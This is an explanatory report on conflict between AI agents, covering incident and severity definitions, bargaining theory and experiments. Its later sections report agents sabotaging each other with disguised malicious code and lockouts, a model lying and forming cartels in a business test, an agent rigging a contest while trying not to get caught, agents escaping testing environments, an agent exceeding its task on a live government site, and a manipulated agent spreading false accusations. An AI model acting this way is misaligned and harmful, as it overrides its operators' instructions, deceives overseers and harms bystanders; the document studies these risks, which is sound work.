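# Conflict between advanced AI systems as a catastrophic risk, and how to classify the severity of incidents

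## What a conflict between AI systems is, and what a severity rating is for

A conflict between AI systems occurs when AI agents with incompatible aims act against one another in a way that harms at least one of them or bystanders. Suppose two companies rent space on the same computing platform, and each has told an AI agent to keep its application fast. The first agent raises its application's share of the memory, and the second reverses the change and raises its own application's share. They keep doing this, and every change restarts the platform. After a few hundred restarts, the platform fails and takes down the booking system of a clinic unconnected to either company.

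Nobody in this story wanted harm, and each agent did what its company asked. Someone still has to classify the event and rate its severity, but researchers and governments have only partly agreed on the terms to use.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Definitions vary, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) is largely a comparison of them. Inria (2026) quotes a definition from a technical survey that stresses the pursuit of "complex goals with minimal human intervention". The boundary between an agent and an ordinary AI system is blurry, but when judging an event, the useful question is whether the system could change something outside itself without a person approving each step.

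An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact and adapt to one another. The two agents on the platform formed such a system, although nobody had designed it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extensive classification of failures in multi-agent systems. It sorts them by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

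Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible aims fail to act together. Researchers demonstrated this by giving extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Although both had the same goal, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes on a shared simulated road, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

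Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or that their operators did not want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. Such software can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with the deliberately trivial example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little, and other diners find every table taken. They formally define conflict as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier in a setting where the agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash. An outcome is on that frontier if no agent could do better without another doing worse.

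Suppose the platform has 100 units of memory and the two applications request 70 and 60. A split of 55 and 45 would keep both running, while the crash leaves both with nothing. By the formal definition, the crash is a conflict and the split is not, even though the split gives each application less than it requested.

This section's working definition differs from that of Hammond and colleagues in two ways. It requires agents to act against one another, so it excludes a case they would count, in which agents overfish a lake without ever reacting to each other's catch. It also includes fights in which one side's gain is entirely the other's loss, which they set aside because the two sides have nothing to gain from cooperating. An intruding agent and the agent defending a network may well be in that position.

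Distinguishing conflict from miscoordination matters because the two respond differently to progress in AI. Agents that share a goal and can communicate have no reason to mislead each other, so one can announce its move and the others can follow. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems improve, whereas more capable agents may produce worse outcomes in conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' objectives. As a rough test, an investigator can ask whether the agents would have stopped had they known everything about each other's instructions. Two agents that both restart the same failed service would have stopped, while two that each need most of the memory might have carried on.

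Seven risk factors can cause any of the three failures: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group of agents has but no single member does), and weaknesses in multi-agent security. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, described most of these dynamics as not yet present. The taxonomy identifies mechanisms but does not estimate how often they operate.

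### Who set the agents against each other

Besides what the agents did, a description of a conflict should include how they came to be opposed, because that largely determines who can stop them.

In the platform case, the operators meant no harm but gave their agents incompatible instructions. Such agents can conflict even if neither is faulty or disobedient. Hammond and colleagues point out that alignment, in the sense of making an agent do what its own operator intends, does not prevent conflict between agents whose operators have diverging interests. The usual remedy is for the operators to talk and for one of them to change an instruction. It may be harder to notice that a second agent exists, because each company sees only a setting that keeps changing back.

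Rival states or firms may also send agents against each other on purpose. Palantir, an American software company, has built planning tools for armed forces using language models. Systems that advise commanders could escalate a confrontation faster than anyone intended. Outside the military, an agent might extort a competitor by hacking its AI system to limit the system's resources. Hammond and colleagues warn that if offensive skills grow faster than defensive ones, such attacks could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. Calling the other operator is less likely to help in these conflicts, because at least one side wants the advantage the fight might bring.

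Agents outside anyone's control may also fight a defender's agents or each other. This possibility is no longer remote. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), refer to recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Google escaped their testing environments. An escape becomes a conflict only when another agent acts against the escaped one. No operator can then end the fight by withdrawing an instruction, so the defenders must contain the agent by other means.

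An event can change from one of these kinds to another. For example, a firm may send an agent to disrupt a competitor and lose control of it halfway through. Whoever classifies an event early should therefore expect to revisit the label.

### Incident, hazard and disaster

Much of the vocabulary for harmful AI events comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which followed a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

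An AI incident, in their wording, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four sorts of harm qualify:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
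- harm to property (which includes financial loss), communities or the environment.

The paper explicitly includes incidents that arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, so a conflict needs no special category to count. The companies' losses alone are enough for the platform failure to qualify.

An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that almost caused harm before intervention or luck stopped them. The conflict between these agents would have been a hazard if an engineer had frozen the platform's settings after the fiftieth restart, before anyone lost money or an appointment.

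A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

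The irreversibility requirement is a poor fit for conflicts over networks, because engineers can often restore what the agents broke. Under a literal reading, a regional power cut that ends after four days would not meet the infrastructure test and would have to qualify through deaths, injuries or serious economic damage. But Perset and Aranda describe all these definitions as drafts or working versions, and they allow each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

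The OECD appears not to have revised the core definitions since. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeated the definitions of incident and hazard unchanged, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still used the 2024 text in early December 2026. The 2025 framework added a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Severity is a mandatory field, and its possible answers include hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The field for an interaction between several AI systems is optional, so a report could be complete without recording that the incident was a conflict between AI systems.

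Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events as incidents, according to the comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Legislators have also written their own definitions of "serious incident". Two organisations can therefore agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether it was an incident.

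### Severity, likelihood and urgency

Severity is how bad the harm from an event is. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A one in a thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as a certainty of 10 deaths, but the first event would be far more severe. For conflicts between AI agents, the probability is often harder to estimate than the severity. In their OECD post, Régis and her colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood, the severity or both, and they place many emerging AI risks in this category.

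Rating the harm that has already happened avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no forecast, but rating the harm an event could credibly have caused requires judgement. The two ratings should be recorded separately, as an actual level and a potential level, because a single combined level would make a near miss look either trivial or catastrophic.

Urgency, unlike severity, is about how quickly someone must act to keep the harm from growing. The platform conflict has done almost no harm after ten restarts, but it needs attention within minutes. A theft of medical records that ended last month may be far more severe, but there may be less to gain from acting quickly.

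Most severity ratings use an ordinal scale, in which the levels are ranked but the steps between them need not be equal. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the scale does not specify how much worse. Suppose one month has two events at level 3, and the next has one at level 1 and one at level 5. The average is 3 in both months. If the five levels were instead labeled 1, 2, 5, 50 and 1,000, their ranking would be the same, but the averages would be 5 and 500.5. Because comparing averages gives different results depending on the labels, it is better to report the number of events at each level. For the same reason, multiplying a level by a probability does not produce a meaningful risk score.

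The OECD's five answers only partly form such a scale, because they mix actual and potential harm. A serious hazard that nearly cut off a city's water may deserve more attention than an incident in which one firm lost an afternoon's sales, even though the form lists the hazard lower.

### Four uses of a rating

The first use of a severity rating is to decide who responds. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident monitoring in which staff or software separate false alarms from real events, then assign a severity level that determines the response. This rating has to be made early, with poor information. In a conflict between AI systems, the company making it may be able to see only one of the agents.

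A severity rating can also determine who must be told about an incident, by serving as an escalation trigger, a condition that obliges someone to pass the matter to a higher authority. Demands for disclosure are hard to apply without a threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website after the practice form failed to load. None went through. The White House's AI task force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Read literally, that demand applies equally to 20 incomplete applications and to a regional blackout.

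A third use of severity ratings is choosing which incidents to investigate, since nobody can examine every event in depth. Perset and colleagues expect common reporting to enable deeper investigations of serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists wider purposes for collecting reports: preventing repeats, finding new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. A near miss can serve several of these purposes as well as a disaster can. Mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. An investigator who chose cases only by actual harm would overlook near misses such as the agents that an engineer stopped at the fiftieth restart.

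The last use of a severity rating is to count incidents over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups press reports into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of coverage. These figures reflect attention as well as harm. Severity levels could help separate a rise in reporting from a rise in damage, but only if they cover the relevant kinds of damage. In the OECD monitor, as Perset and colleagues described it, severity related mostly to physical harm, and its values included hazard, injury and death. Those values are poorly suited to a conflict between AI systems that wrecks servers but injures nobody.

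Counting incidents also requires a rule for what makes one incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has not settled when an incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows the whole conflict on the platform to be recorded as one incident but does not require it, so one registry could report one incident while another counts each restart and reports 300.

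## Finding out why AI systems would fight instead of settling

Fighting wastes resources. When two agents crash a platform that both need, each gets less than it would have from a sensible split. If they can foresee this, they have a reason to agree on a split beforehand. Wars between states raise the same puzzle, and much of the theory of conflict between AI systems comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation must show both why an attack might look attractive and what keeps the two sides from a deal they would both prefer to fighting.

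Suppose agents A and B dispute the spare capacity of a shared computing platform, and all of it is worth 1 to each. Either can start a fight by trying to lock the other out, and the winner takes everything. A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses work worth 0.1 in a fight, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than a fight. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general it runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the losses that fighting causes A and B, so its width is the sum of those losses.

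The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory (even if the sides disagree about it), that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the choice of programming language for an application. Powell (2006) replied that a bargaining range exists even then, because the sides can draw lots. If the draw gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6, each side expects 0.1 more than it would from fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on failures of cooperation, suggests that the sides could instead award the prize to the winner of a simulated fight, if both trust the simulation. But Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a later essay on AI systems with general abilities, that the loser has no reason to hand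 over the prize unless something binds it to do so.

The model includes only the costs that the two sides care about. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens suffer, but conflicts between AI agents may usually be like this. An agent told only to keep one application fast may give almost no weight to the platform's repair bill, and neither agent counts the harm to patients who lose their clinic appointments. If each agent counts the cost of a fight as 0.01 instead of 0.1, the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61, and a small error in either side's estimate can eliminate it.

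### Hidden strength

Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning and knows this because it has found a flaw in B's defences, but B puts A's chance at 0.4. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A will accept no share below 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and B will concede no more than 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. No split satisfies both, so they fight. If B had known A's true chance, they could have settled on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8.

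A could tell B the truth, but a weaker A would have the same reason to claim a 0.7 chance, so B has little reason to believe it. Proving the claim would require A to reveal the flaw, which B could then repair. This is why Fearon argues that missing information alone does not explain a war, and that there must also be an incentive to bluff or conceal.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan could not simply tell Russia this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

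A fight can also break out when both sides agree on the odds but one does not know how much fighting would harm the other. Suppose A again has a 0.6 chance of winning, and a fight would harm B by either 0.1 or 0.3. A thinks the larger harm is three times as likely. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if the harm would be 0.3. A expects 0.5 from a fight, so demanding 0.9 gives it an average of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is more than 0.7, so A rationally accepts a one in four chance of a fight.

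AI agents may have a lot to hide, including flaws they have found, tools they have built and the number of copies of themselves they can run. According to Clifton's agenda, they also lack the signals of intent that evolution gave people, such as visible anger. But AI systems may be able to reveal private information in ways that people cannot. Two agents could each copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only what is needed to reach a bargain. B would then learn that A's 0.7 was genuine without learning what the secret flaw was.

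Being able to prove their strength is sometimes enough to make agents reveal it. The strongest have every reason to do so, and the next strongest must then follow, or others will take their silence for weakness, and so on down the line. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when revealing strength also exposes a vulnerability, as it does for an agent whose strength is knowing a secret flaw in its rival's defences. Clifton therefore proposes conditional disclosure, in which agent A reveals its strength only after agent B has committed to a particular agreement and to not using what it learns against A. Agents capable of both the disclosure and the commitment always have an efficient settlement available.

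It is much less clear whether real systems could do this. Access to another agent's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is not enough by itself to tell how hard the agent would fight. For very complex systems, the only way to find out might be to run expensive simulations of their behavior, and the side running them would still have to trust that it had received the right weights.

### The advantage of striking first

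The range can also vanish when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if B does. A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. B expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from striking first, so it will concede A at most 0.55, which is less than A requires.

A deal might give A 0.6 and B 0.4. If both attacked at once and A had a 0.6 chance of winning, A would expect 0.5 and B 0.3, so both prefer the deal to that fight. But A would expect 0.65 from a surprise attack, and B would expect 0.45 from one. A trustworthy third party that punished whichever side attacked first could make the deal hold. Without one, no split is stable if the gap between A's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when B does (here 0.30) exceeds the total value that fighting destroys (0.20).

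Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. The problem arises only when attacking first improves the odds of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, the range narrows but does not disappear. Fearon doubted that the extreme case was common among states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, he found none who thought one side would always want to strike first, whatever the two had agreed. He expected first-strike advantages mainly to narrow the range and so make it harder to reach a settlement when the sides' strength is hidden.

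The extreme case may be more common in software. An agent that revokes its rival's access to a machine leaves the rival with no way to respond on that machine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had to rewrite the same application in three different languages, and many runs ended this way. The danger is greater when an agent can discover a rival and lock it out within seconds, because the operators have no time to talk and waiting to learn the rival's goals becomes risky.

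A lockout, unlike a bullet, can often be reversed. If each operator keeps a recent backup and a separate way back into the machine, striking first gains much less. Suppose these precautions bring A's chances to 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. The range then reopens between 0.55 and 0.65.

### A promise the stronger side will not keep

An agent may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose the prize is worth 1 this month and 1 again next month, and a fight this month decides who gets both. A fight still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will rise to 0.8 next month, when A receives more hardware.

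If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, A will be able to demand 0.9 next month, because B could then expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting. Even if A gives up this month's entire prize, B gets no more than 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 by waiting, so it attacks now.

Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.7 in each month, because B would have received 1.4 in total instead of 1.3, and A 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from the fight. But once A has its new hardware, it has a strong incentive to demand more. B therefore cannot rely on A's promise, even though A is not hiding anything and B understands A perfectly. Fearon notes that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it also fears a future attack.

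The size of the change matters. If A's chance rose only to 0.5, A could demand no more than 0.6 next month. B could then get up to 1.4 by waiting, and A could avoid war by making concessions now. Powell sees large, rapid shifts in power as the common mechanism behind preventive wars, first-strike advantages and disputes over assets that affect future strength.

AI systems could produce such shifts in power often. An agent that gains hardware can copy itself onto it at once, whereas a state needs years to train an army. A model update could have a similar effect overnight. The hope that rival AI systems will keep each other in check depends partly on their relative strengths not changing this quickly.

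AI systems may fight instead of settling when giving up the disputed resource would strengthen the other side in later disputes. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Computing power and administrator rights could be used in the same way. An agent may lose little by conceding some memory, but conceding administrator rights may leave it unable to resist later demands. According to Fearon, this mechanism causes war only if even the smallest possible concession sharply changes each side's odds of winning. Granting permissions in small, revocable pieces should therefore make such disputes easier to settle.

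In Fearon's model, the rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting its new strength. An AI system might go further and bind its future behaviour. Clifton's agenda describes a construction that the computer scientist Tennenholtz published in 2004 for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two codes are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then defect.

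The construction depends on the submitted program controlling what the agent does. Clifton imagines two robots that read each other's code and then press a button. A robot could show one program and then press a button its rival did not expect. Hammond and colleagues write that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

Agents built on the same model might not need to read any code. Each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the other probably will too. But when Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their overall rewards.

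### When binding commitments cause the fight

An agent that can make a binding promise can usually make a binding threat as well. Carrying out a threat after the victim has refused normally leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. A commitment device removes that reason by binding the threatener to follow through. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the data after payment.

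Two sides may also commit at the same time. Clifton's agenda models this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. With these payoffs, driving on is better for a driver who thinks the other is less than 10% likely to do so. Two agents that each estimate this chance at 5% will therefore both commit and crash.

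An agent can gain an advantage by committing to a position before its rival does, which creates pressure to commit early, before learning much about the other side. Transparency can reduce the danger, because an agent that sees its rival preparing a commitment can react in time. But it can also increase the danger, because an agent gains from committing only if its rival can see the commitment.

Some commitments are credible only because no person can stop them from being carried out. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use Perimeter to show how a deterrent can become dangerous if it is hard to override. Leaving a person in charge does not entirely remove the danger. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated US missile defence system shot down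 a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Less rigid commitments might help avoid conflict. An agent could demand a particular split instead of the whole prize, and commit to carrying out its threat only if its rival refuses. If both agents work out the fair split by the same rule, their commitments are compatible. If they use different rules or estimate the payoffs differently, the agents may still carry out their threats, so Clifton suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single offer.

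Another proposal would make failed threats less harmful. An agent could respond to a threat against something worthless, such as an empty folder, exactly as it would to a threat against its operator's data. If the folder is slightly easier to threaten, a rational extortionist will threaten it instead, and if the negotiation fails, only the folder is lost. Clifton calls this a surrogate goal. It works only if the extortionist believes the agent will respond this way, which is hard to demonstrate when nobody can directly inspect the agent's goals.

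### Fights without a failed bargain

All of this assumes that each side weighs its options and picks the best one, which Fearon did not think real leaders always do. If private information about strength often caused wars, leaders in a crisis should sometimes see an opponent stand firm and conclude that their own chances of winning were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, and suggested that limits on reasoning might explain more disagreements about strength than private information does. AI agents may also follow rough habits learned in training instead of calculating expected values.

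One such habit is taking instructions too literally. Someone who asks for new shoes also wants them to fit and not to cost a month's rent. Anthropic warns that an agent may pursue the stated request and sacrifice everything the user left unstated. An agent might be told to migrate an application to the Rust language, but not what to do if someone else is migrating it to Go. A sensible employee would stop and ask, but an agent that treats completion as its only aim will see the other migration as an obstacle to remove.

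Agents may also mistake interference for hostility. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the three agents were copies of the same model and did not know at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Some disabled the others' accounts or disguised malicious code as a rival's work. No agent had made or refused an offer before the sabotage began. The agents that stopped fighting did so after recognising that their rivals had conflicting instructions.

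This mistake is easier to correct than one about hidden strength. An agent has little reason to lie about having been told to use Go, so a message explaining its instructions may end the suspicion. The agents' goals would still conflict, though, and someone would still have to choose a language. Operators could encourage such messages by requiring agents to identify themselves and state their task before undoing another agent's change.

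Training can make agents more inclined to fight. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, harming an opponent is as useful as improving. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may have produced spite in animals. In the first example, if each agent values its own result minus half of its rival's, the range of settlements both would accept shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63, because the damage to the other agent offsets part of the fight's cost to each. If each cares only about the difference between the two results, the range shrinks to the single point 0.6. Even a tiny disagreement about the odds can then leave them with no settlement both would accept.

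Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes what may be an early example. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. This is fairly good evidence that the training caused the behaviour and that developers can undo it. But the training had a legitimate purpose, since an agent that others can easily exploit represents its user poorly.

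Anderson expects similar pressure when developers divide credit for a shared task according to each agent's apparent contribution. Agents could learn to claim others' work or hide their own so that others can't claim it. Adding another AI system to penalise this conduct may not be enough, because agents have an incentive to learn subtler versions of it as long as it earns high rewards. An AI system that learns from people's choices may also pick up vengefulness, or a tendency to see every gain for a rival as a loss, even if those people would not endorse such traits on reflection.

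### Would more capable systems bargain better?

There is a good case that conflict should become rarer as AI improves. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could search a larger set of possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. Very capable systems might jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, which would prevent the stronger side from breaking its promise. If agents could reveal all relevant information and bind themselves to any agreement, hidden strength and untrustworthy promises would no longer be reasons to fight.

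But getting to that point may be dangerous. Clifton argues that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Even when they can build more transparent systems, doing so may take time, and an agent that takes that time may fall behind a less scrupulous rival. Partial progress could also make things worse, because if threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make more of them, and some will be carried out. However skilled agents become, they will still have to make some commitments before they know what others have committed to.

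Skill at bargaining also doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose to bargain. A skilled negotiator may still prefer a lockout if it is quick, easy and likely to succeed, and greater ability can make an agent better at both. Anthropic found that more capable models in the migration experiment were not necessarily more cooperative and could use force more quickly. Its Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, although nearly all runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The truces support the optimistic view, but an early lockout could still harm anyone who needs the application in the meantime.

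A settlement between agents may also fail to serve the people they work for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to decide which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. Rust won, and the other two agents conceded, abandoning their instructions under an agreement their users had never approved.

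## Weighing the evidence from experiments and real incidents

Almost all direct evidence of AI agents fighting each other comes from experiments. In the large incidents that became public by late 2026, agents mostly attacked outside companies, often with other agents' help. This might mean agents are more inclined to cooperate than to fight. It might also reflect where companies have run many agents side by side and which failures people noticed.

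### A fight over one application

The most direct evidence is the migration experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Three copies of a model, at first unaware of each other, had to rewrite one application in three different languages. Each copy had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and a fourth machine held the server side of the application. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

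Besides disabling accounts and disguising code, agents wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs, and some of their malware copied itself. The attacks grew more aggressive as the agents responded to each other.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest were still unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens in the unresolved group. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

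In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. Some left written apologies. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access, and only later agreed to stop. These runs appear to count as truces, so a run that ended in a truce may still have involved more than minor conflict.

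The experiment shows that agents can start sabotaging each other without anyone telling them to. It cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere, because Anthropic created the conflict by using three instructions that no single result could satisfy. The 120 runs repeat one scenario, so they measure how consistently a model behaves in it. The agents could also revoke each other's access to the shared machine, and operators who withhold that right would prevent many of the lockouts.

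All the agents came from one developer, and the three in each run were copies of one model. Copies may reach a truce more easily because each can guess how the others reason, but they may also all escalate at the same time. Experiments that mix models from several developers could show which effect is stronger. Telling some agents about the others at the start would help separate the effect of surprise from that of incompatible instructions.

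Anthropic writes that a behaviour it observed in real deployment inspired the test. The post does not describe that behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell whether agents sabotaged each other or only overwrote each other's work. Anthropic's statement is still a reason to think that the scenario is not far-fetched.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The agents in Anthropic's experiment could stop fighting once they realised that their rivals were not hostile, but in a crisis simulation each side is told that it faces a real adversary. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

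On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

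| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are imprecise because each model played few games. Each played 14 times if its game against itself counts twice, so Gemini's 7% is one game and GPT-5.2's 14% is two. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. In the two GPT-5.2 games, an accident turned a less extreme (though still nuclear) choice into full nuclear war.

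No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even the minimal one. The mildest action that any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of the uses of tactical weapons.

Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the game's design. Every game produced a winner, so a player who gave ground moved towards a loss. Two companies whose agents share a computing platform can both benefit, so their agents would have more reason to compromise.

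The effect of deadlines is probably the most useful finding for anyone testing agents. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a time limit. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. A developer that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it passive. However, Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines can't be fully isolated, because they belonged to particular scenarios.

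Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude that regarded each other as reliable used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns. One game of each kind isn't enough to support a general rule.

These results are weak evidence about what AI agents would do with real weapons or real networks. The models were playing assigned characters, including a risk-taking leader, and all three models are old as of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that language models do not become cautious by default when a scenario describes a high-stakes rivalry. Payne cites a similar earlier finding by Lamparth and colleagues that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

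### People who turn agents against each other

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the conflict into the task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) was less scripted. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited 20 researchers to try to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own email accounts and storage, and they talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat service.

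In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to adopt written rules that the researcher could later change. The researcher then added a day on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash complied by sending a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. It also removed people from the chat server and passed the rules on to a third agent without being asked.

A human attacker caused this conflict, since Ash had no dispute with Flux. An investigator who looked only at the email might have blamed a rivalry between the two agents. Attackers can use the same kind of manipulation to turn an agent against a person. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named man was planning violence, and Ash sent the false accusation to its whole mailing list.

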